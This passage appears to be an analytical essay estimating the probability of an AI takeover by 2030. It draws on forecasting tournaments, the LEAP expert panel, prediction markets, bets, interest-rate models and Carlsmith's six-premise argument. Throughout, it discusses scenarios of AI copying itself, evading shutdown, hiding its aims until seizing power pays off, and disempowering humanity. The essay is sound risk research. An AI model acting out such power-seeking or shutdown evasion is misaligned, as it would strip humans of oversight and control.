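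| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
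| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The first of these is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds all three abilities in the most advanced AI. It was among the best at narrowing the disagreement between the two sides. A positive finding would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten. But the sceptics thought this so unlikely that, on average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

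Anyone with a very low estimate must also think it very unlikely that they will see evidence that would change their mind. Suppose someone who now says 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of later moving to 1%. Their forecast today would have to be at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, which is twice what they say now.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would not change it if alignment researchers became calmer. This may be reasonable, since trusted colleagues usually have a reason for changing their minds, but it also means a single result is unlikely to settle the argument.

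Few of the cruxes have been settled, because the deadline for most is 2030. The clearest exception is whether AI would solve a novel mathematical problem, which on any ordinary reading it has. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The sceptics had thought AI solving a novel problem twice as likely as the concerned group did, and by both groups' own figures the result should hardly change their estimates.

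The question about the five alignment researchers is still open, but Christiano is one of them, and his recent estimates do not suggest a halving. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators make all three findings before then.

On a question closer to takeover, participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median was 2045, 15 years after 2030, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some participants might welcome such a change, so it isn't the same as a takeover by misaligned AI. The groups were much closer on the probability that AI would do some kind of severe harm in the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

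### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament held in 2022 cannot show what its participants think now. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public roughly once a month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at AI companies. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

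The panel's most relevant question for 2030 came in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Using the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe, panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause one if progress were slow and if it were rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. For catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

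Rapid progress raises the forecast risk about fivefold for 2050 and 2100, as the institute says, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

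### Combining the two scenarios

A single forecast for 2030 requires a probability for each scenario. The obvious source is the panel's first wave in 2025, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. In the rapid scenario, as defined in that wave, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cancer cures by itself.

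The institute first mistakenly reported these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. One critic compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might well have an 80% chance of victory. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

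The same critic objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, leaving no separate option for people who expected less. A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

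If the shares are used as weights anyway, the average risk of catastrophe by 2030 depends on how dangerous moderate progress is. If it is as dangerous as slow progress, the average is 0.77 × 0.08% + 0.23 × 1%, or about 0.3%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, the average is 0.28 × 0.08% + 0.72 × 1%, or about 0.7%.

These results are only indicative, even apart from the problem with the weights, because multiplying medians can give a number that doesn't represent the typical panellist. Suppose three experts put the chance of rapid progress at 5%, 20% and 80%, and the risk of catastrophe if it happens at 10%, 0.1% and 1% respectively. The median chance is 20% and the median risk is 1%, which multiply to 0.2%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.8%, with a median of 0.5%. Avoiding this problem would require each person's own pair of answers, and LEAP collected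 the weights and the risks almost a year apart.

The panel's AGI forecasts suggest a much lower probability of rapid progress. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

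Multiplying the expert figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower. The rapid scenario also requires physical skills, so 23% by 2030 looks far too high as an estimate of what the panel believed. If rapid progress gets a weight of 5% and the slow scenario's risk applies to everything else, the average is 0.13%. LEAP's answers therefore suggest a chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.1% and 0.7%. In 2022, with eight years left instead of four and a half, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35%.

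### What the panel imagines by rapid progress

LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, helps explain why the forecast risk under rapid progress is only 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the wave's forecasts of the benefits of AI under similar scenarios. The median expert thought that if AI matched the best humans by 2030, rich economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

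That would be a remarkable boom, but well short of a takeoff in which AI goes far beyond human level within months. Someone who expects AI to only double or triple the growth rate, twenty years after it matches the best humans, probably doesn't imagine it overpowering every army by 2030, although regulation or a shortage of robots could also keep growth slow. The low probability of catastrophe may therefore mean that few panellists expect a takeoff, not that they think one would be safe.

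Experts in the ninth wave also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened by then, a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. In the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, the average estimate for a catastrophe from misalignment alone over a similar period was about 17%, although the threshold for deaths was a million. This comparison suggests that the MIT figures are high, though the studies used different experts and the MIT definition included other kinds of damage.

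### LEAP's forecasts against events

The panel has already made some large errors about AI progress. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts answered the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000 that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter no more than 30%.

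Navier–Stokes is one of the seven, so the event happened within a year of the survey. That doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but the event came much earlier than most panellists expected. If the chance had been the same every year until 2040, a 60% total would mean about 6% in the first year. Experts who expected AI to improve gradually must have put the chance for the first year even lower.

Progress in programming surprised the panel sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a test of very hard programming tasks by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. One reader cautioned that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three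 between them. In the panel's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, already close to that forecast, before the survey ended.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists somewhat raised their expectations that AI will have a very large effect on society by 2040. Superforecasters' expectations rose about twice as much as experts', though most people's answers changed little.

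These errors make the slow scenario a poor guide to 2030. In its original description, AI rarely found new solutions to difficult problems, and human-run laboratories still made almost all real breakthroughs. Household robots may still fit that description, but mathematics no longer does. An updated LEAP estimate should therefore give less weight to the 0.08% and more to the 1%.

But even someone certain of rapid progress would get only 1% from the panel's median figures, so faster progress alone cannot bring LEAP's estimate close to Christiano's, which is in the tens of per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the difference between a takeover and a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and from disagreement about whether very capable AI would seek power and succeed.

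## Prediction platforms, bets and interest rates

Anyone can join a prediction platform and change their forecast at any time, while bettors and bond traders risk money on their expectations. None of these sources gives a direct probability of an AI takeover by 2030. The closest platform questions ask about events milder or deadlier than a takeover, and they often draw only a few forecasters. Betting on a catastrophe also has little value for people who would die in it, since they couldn't use their winnings.

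### The administrative disempowerment question

The public question closest to an AI takeover by 2030 is whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote it for a project that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. Each interviewee named earlier events that would greatly change their estimate of that risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each would raise or lower the estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most with precise rules.

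They then measured the value of information of each question on a shortlist, meaning how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk. As with the cruxes in the institute's debate between sceptics and worriers, a question scores low if forecasters are almost sure of the answer. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the one about administrative disempowerment scored highest for both superforecasters and experts.

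If the event happened, the eight superforecasters would multiply their probability of extinction by an average of 13, almost entirely because one of them would raise it from 0.1% to 10%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance. The other seven would on average leave their estimates unchanged. The five experts who answered the question would roughly double theirs.

The expert who suggested the event imagined AI locking many people out of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final rules leave out the response. They require credible reports that at least one of these things has happened by 2030:

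- In one country, AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- In a liberal democracy, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, including by throwing out their votes.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports.
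- AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months.
- AI systems legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

None of these conditions requires an AI to act against its operators. A government that used AI to censor the internet for a tenth of its people would meet the fourth condition while remaining fully in charge. One commenter on Manifold objected that most people would take the phrase to mean an AI taking over a national government.

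The superforecasters in the study gave the event an average probability of 16%, and the five experts gave it 37%. In January 2025 the figure on Metaculus was 7.9%, from 16 forecasters. On Manifold it was 34% in March 2025 and still 34% in December, with the same five traders. They had traded a total of 65 units of the site's play money, of which new users receive 1,000. The four figures come from at most 34 people in total, too few to show whether 8% or 37% is closer to the truth.

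A related market shows how carelessly prices can be set when few people trade. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* had two traders in May 2026. It put the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 34% if an administrative disempowerment happened before 2030 and 8% if it didn't. The probability was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030 and 5% if it didn't, so the overall probability could be at most 13%. But it was 45% if developers shut down an AI before 2050 for seeking power and 13% if they didn't, so the overall probability had to be at least 13%. These prices are consistent only if such a shutdown is impossible.

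### Extinction questions on Metaculus and Manifold

More people have answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), a Metaculus question that stood at 2% with 142 forecasters in October 2025. Most of that probability falls after 2030. In June 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI was February 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. If AGI has a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the 2% implies at most about a 0.7% chance of extinction by then.

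Manifold's figures are higher. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* linked in September 2024 to a market that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 7%. Another market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, stood at 5% with seven traders. The deaths have to occur within three months, but any extinction that quick would also count, so this market should probably have the higher price. A Manifold trader noticed that a market on extinction from any cause was priced below the one on extinction from AI, which is a clearer inconsistency.

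Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, commented that in most cases where AI kills half a billion people, it kills everyone. He offered this as an explanation for the low price of the 5% market, which can pay out only if Manifold still works afterward.

### Why markets misprice a takeover

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the start of 2030, three years from now, if an AI takeover has happened. Ignoring interest, a buyer who thinks a takeover is 20% likely should pay up to 20 cents. But if the buyer expects only a 25% chance of being alive and able to spend the dollar after a takeover, the contract is worth 20 × 0.25 = 5 cents. A contract on human extinction is worth nothing unless the buyer can sell it first.

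A sceptic who is certain there will be no takeover can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there has been none. If ordinary savings earn 5% a year, a dollar in three years is worth 1 ÷ 1.05³, or about 86 cents, today. The sceptic has no reason to pay more than that, so the takeover contract can stay at 14 cents even if everyone thinks a takeover is impossible. If the takeover contract were priced at 7 cents, a sceptic would pay 93 cents to receive a dollar, a return of about 2.5% a year.

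The first problem pushes prices down and the second holds them up, so a price of 7% could come from worried traders or complacent ones. With play money, traders also lose little by being wrong. LessWrong user scrooge mcduck concludes that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A comment on a list of such markets by Kendiukhov calls them "mana-weighted polls", mana being the play money.

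The administrative disempowerment question largely avoids the problem of collecting winnings, because almost everyone would survive the event. A market on a bloodless takeover might avoid it too, if the AI let people keep their money.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

A bet can also avoid the problem by paying the pessimist first, so that they can spend the money before the catastrophe they predict. In January 2017 Caplan (2017), an economist, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

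The terms cover extinction more than takeover. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if an AI rules them. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

The probability implied by the bet depends on what else the money could earn. Let p be the chance that Yudkowsky wins and r the yearly return after inflation on an ordinary investment. Over 13 years, the bet is fair when

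100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

If other investments return nothing, p is 50%. If they return 2% a year, p is 35%, and at 5.5% it is about zero. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner said that without the public debate it was "really just a loan".

Prepayment also moves the risk of not being paid from the pessimist to the optimist. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay after losing, the break-even probability at a 2% return would fall to about 28%.

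Even 35% is not Yudkowsky's forecast, since he wrote under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going. The bet is better evidence of Caplan's view, because he had good reason to accept it only if he thought the danger was well below the break-even figure.

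In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with much steeper terms, paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. That is a real return of at least 19% a year. If Colbourn could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the bet would be worthwhile only if he thought extinction by then was at least about 46% likely. At 10% above inflation, the threshold would be about 27%.

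Colbourn had already accepted a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The other bettor, who guesses the yearly risk of extinction is one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive. Someone who thinks such a donation might help prevent a disaster could accept these terms with a much lower estimate of the risk.

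Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. This is some evidence that few people are nearly certain of doom. But someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely also thinks there is an 80% chance they will have to repay the debt.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. People who expect to be dead in a few years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be vastly richer. Either belief, if widely held, would leave less money available to lend and push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form, the relationship is

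r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might die. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the authors' benchmark for the effect of advanced AI that stays under control, gives a rate of 31%.

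Their full model includes uncertainty about when such AI arrives and whether it kills everyone. A 50% chance of it arriving within five years would raise the 30-year real rate by 13 percentage points. The US rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were giving very little weight to AI arriving that soon. The model is much less informative about whether AI will be dangerous. On a slower timetable, changing the chance that advanced AI is misaligned from zero to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

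A risk confined to the next few years would also be hard to see in a 30-year rate. Suppose investors expect a 20% chance of extinction over the next four years and none afterwards. By the model's logic, this adds almost 6 percentage points to the four-year real rate but only about 0.75 to the 30-year rate. A 1% chance over the same period adds only 0.25 points to the four-year rate, and ordinary changes in central-bank policy could easily hide that. Interest rates might therefore show that investors expect a risk of tens of per cent, but not whether they expect 1% or one in a million.

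The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), examines some of its assumptions. It acknowledges that greater uncertainty about future income can lower interest rates, because people save as a precaution. Growth might also have little effect on rates if people care mainly about how they compare with others, or if new products keep creating new wants. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that "economic growth" is not a single thing. These points weaken the link between rates and prosperity, but not the link between rates and extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds another reason for rates to rise. In its model, households compete to build up wealth before advanced AI arrives, which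 could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

The most important gap for this subject is that an AI takeover need not cause extinction. Chow and colleagues note that disasters people expect to survive are thought to lower real interest rates, because people save as a precaution. Someone who expected to live under AI rule might save more if they thought property would still matter, and less if they thought it would not.

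Investors could also be wrong. Anyone who thinks they are can bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Chow and colleagues report that Christiano had done this. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before a catastrophe. If a takeover happened overnight, they would have no time to do so. Borrowing at a low rate avoids this problem, as Caplan's prepayment does, because the borrower gets the money first.

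### What rates have done since 2022

Basil Halperin said in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the US 30-year real interest rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, its highest level in 20 to 25 years. He attributed the rise mainly to central banks' fight against inflation, and thought technology companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. The rate was still far below what he would expect if investors believed in explosive growth.

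News about AI seems to have lowered interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that coincided with Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moving earlier.

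In a simple version of the standard model, this would mean that a typical release led investors to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors could have expected faster growth. The gains from AI might go to rich households that save much of their income, or they might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

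Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a similar pattern in estimates of the natural real interest rate, the level expected once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Yet across the three-day periods around AI releases, the four estimates they tested fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. The rise in rates is therefore poor evidence that investors now expect doom or explosive growth. But if encouraging AI news can lower yields, low yields are also weaker evidence that investors expect neither.

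## Arguments that multiply the steps to a takeover

Some people list the steps to a takeover, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the chances. They do this so that readers can see which steps a forecaster doubts, which a single market price or survey answer can't show. The formula with three chances (capable AI exists, it seeks power, it wins) is a short example. Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known long one while he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

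### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that six premises would all be true by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. Feasibility (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The AI also makes plans and understands how power over people would help them succeed.
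2. Incentives (80%): people have strong reasons to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. High-impact failure (65%): some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
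5. Disempowerment (40%): this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): the loss of power destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had.

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that break one of the premises, such as the accidental release of a system that nobody wanted to use. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

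Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe, is a value judgement, so a forecast of takeover can leave it out. Doing so makes little difference to his estimate, which is 5.4% with the first five premises and about 5% with all six.

He gave his lowest probabilities to alignment difficulty and disempowerment. On alignment, he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and he expected testing to reveal many problems before release. The difficulty is that developers choose systems that behave well in tests, without directly controlling or fully understanding the objectives those systems pursue. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An AI that had done that much damage would still need to get computing power, money, and human workers or robots while people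 and other AI systems tried to stop it.

### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy invited others to assign their own probabilities to the premises, and twelve of them made their reviews public. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report, first alone and then as a team, and finalized their estimates in May 2023.

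The table compares these with the answers of three invited reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo thought such AI was as likely as not to exist by 2030. Ben Garfinkel expected it later and doubted that "objectives" is a useful way to describe AI systems. David Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument that AI would seek power at all.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
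|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| First five multiplied | 5.4% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

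The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought dangerous AI would probably be feasible by 2070, that people would want to build it, and that building a safe version would probably be much harder. Their probability of takeover is still only a tenth of his, mainly because they put disempowerment at 5% and he put it at 40%, a difference that alone lowers the result by a factor of eight.

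In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts gave different forecasts for 2030 largely because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Over the longer period to 2070, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether people could contain an AI that had already done great damage.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. AI might therefore pass through that range too quickly for anyone to learn from an accident. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He wrote that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

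Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. He was also considering changing his disempowerment figure, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to do much more.

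### The same calculation for 2030

Carlsmith's numbers are for 2070, and a forecast for 2030 can't simply reuse them. The probabilities of feasibility, high-impact failure and disempowerment all depend on the date, because each has to happen before the deadline. Carlsmith expects significant delays between building an AI system and using it widely. He also notes that a misaligned AI might behave well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk, and that wait could easily push a takeover past 2030.

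The date advanced AI arrives hardly affects incentives, and it doesn't affect whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. It affects alignment difficulty indirectly, because an early arrival leaves safety researchers less time.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published estimates from 2027 to 2047 for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Carlsmith's threshold is much lower, and the AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may already meet part of it. But a takeover by 2030 would probably need AI that is better than people at most of the tasks he names, so the illustrations below use this stricter test for feasibility.

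Both sets of inputs are invented. In the late-arrival case, the chance of feasibility is 25%, which is the median estimate for AGI by 2030 among participants at the Summit on Existential Security. Companies also take years to trust the AI with important work. In the early-arrival case, the AI probably exists within a year or two and speeds up its own development, so the later steps take only months.

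| | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Late arrival, by end of 2030 | Early arrival, by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 25% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Takeover | 5.4% | 0.24% | 12% |

The early-arrival result is about 50 times the late-arrival one. Feasibility accounts for a factor of only 3.2, while high-impact failure and disempowerment together account for almost 9. Changing only the feasibility number in Carlsmith's figures to 25% would give 2.1%, nearly nine times the late-arrival result, because the AI would still have until 2070 to finish taking over.

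### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so any error must be in the numbers or the list of steps. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who use this method make three mistakes that lower their estimates. They judge later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, they leave out other routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

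His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six hurdles and giving Trump about a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

A forecaster who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened can make a large error. Suppose a takeover requires companies to release a dangerous AI, governments to ignore early accidents, and security teams to fail to contain it. The forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% chance of each failure, or careless, with a 90% chance of each. Each failure considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the correct figure is the average of 0.1³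 and 0.9³, which is 36.5%. A release would be strong evidence that the world is careless, so the forecaster should then raise the chance that governments ignore the accidents to 82%. If governments do ignore them, the chance that containment fails rises to 89%.

Soares suspects that this explains much of Carlsmith's 5%. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, and 5% lies between the two.

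Carlsmith knew about this problem and tested for it by rewriting the argument with three premises. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he already knew his first answer and was used to thinking in six steps.

Other people's answers suggest that the bias is real. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was watching for the bias. The superforecasters' numbers multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate of 1%, though part of that gap may come from multiplying medians. A fivefold correction matters, but it would still leave the superforecasters far below Soares.

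Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the probabilities of his steps gives a lower bound, because the steps leave out some routes to takeover. But almost any takeover scenario involves capable AI, great damage and disempowerment, and he does not think the omitted routes account for anything close to half of the total risk.

Some people dispute that the method should be called a fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, describes Yudkowsky's three mistakes as a way to "screw up predictive modeling". Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's calculation of the chance of reviving frozen bodies an egregious example of the fallacy, but one commenter could not clearly see any of the three mistakes in it. A former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

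### Does survival need many things to go right?

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so every added premise makes humanity look safer. Listing what must go right instead makes disaster look more likely. In Soares's example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), aligning AI turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently (60%). The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. He invented these figures to illustrate the method, not as a forecast.

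A forecaster can check one kind of list against the other. The chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, so someone who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and a 22.5% chance of survival from Soares's must have made a mistake in at least one of them.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He lists more than a dozen things that have to go right, including that a leading developer has enough of a lead to take its time, that researchers foresee every lethal problem, and that managers can tell real solutions from fake ones. He admits that multiplying the probabilities of these steps as if they were independent would exaggerate the danger, since a world that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He bases his pessimism on a single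 judgement, that humanity will not suddenly become much more competent about AI than it is about everything else.

An argument from a list like this depends on every item being necessary. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. If people could defeat such an AI, they could survive without solving alignment first.

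The argument is also weaker for 2030 than for a lifetime. There would be no takeover by the end of 2030 if sufficiently capable AI had not arrived by then, or had arrived but not yet acted, and neither case requires 20 years of preparation. Soares himself wrote that most of his hope of survival until 2070 came from having more time than he expected.

### Detailed stories seem more likely than they are

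People who estimate the probability of a takeover without breaking it into steps can make the opposite mistake and set it too high. Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes the story seem more likely because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It may have raised the estimates people gave in response to the AI Impacts survey's question about loss of control.

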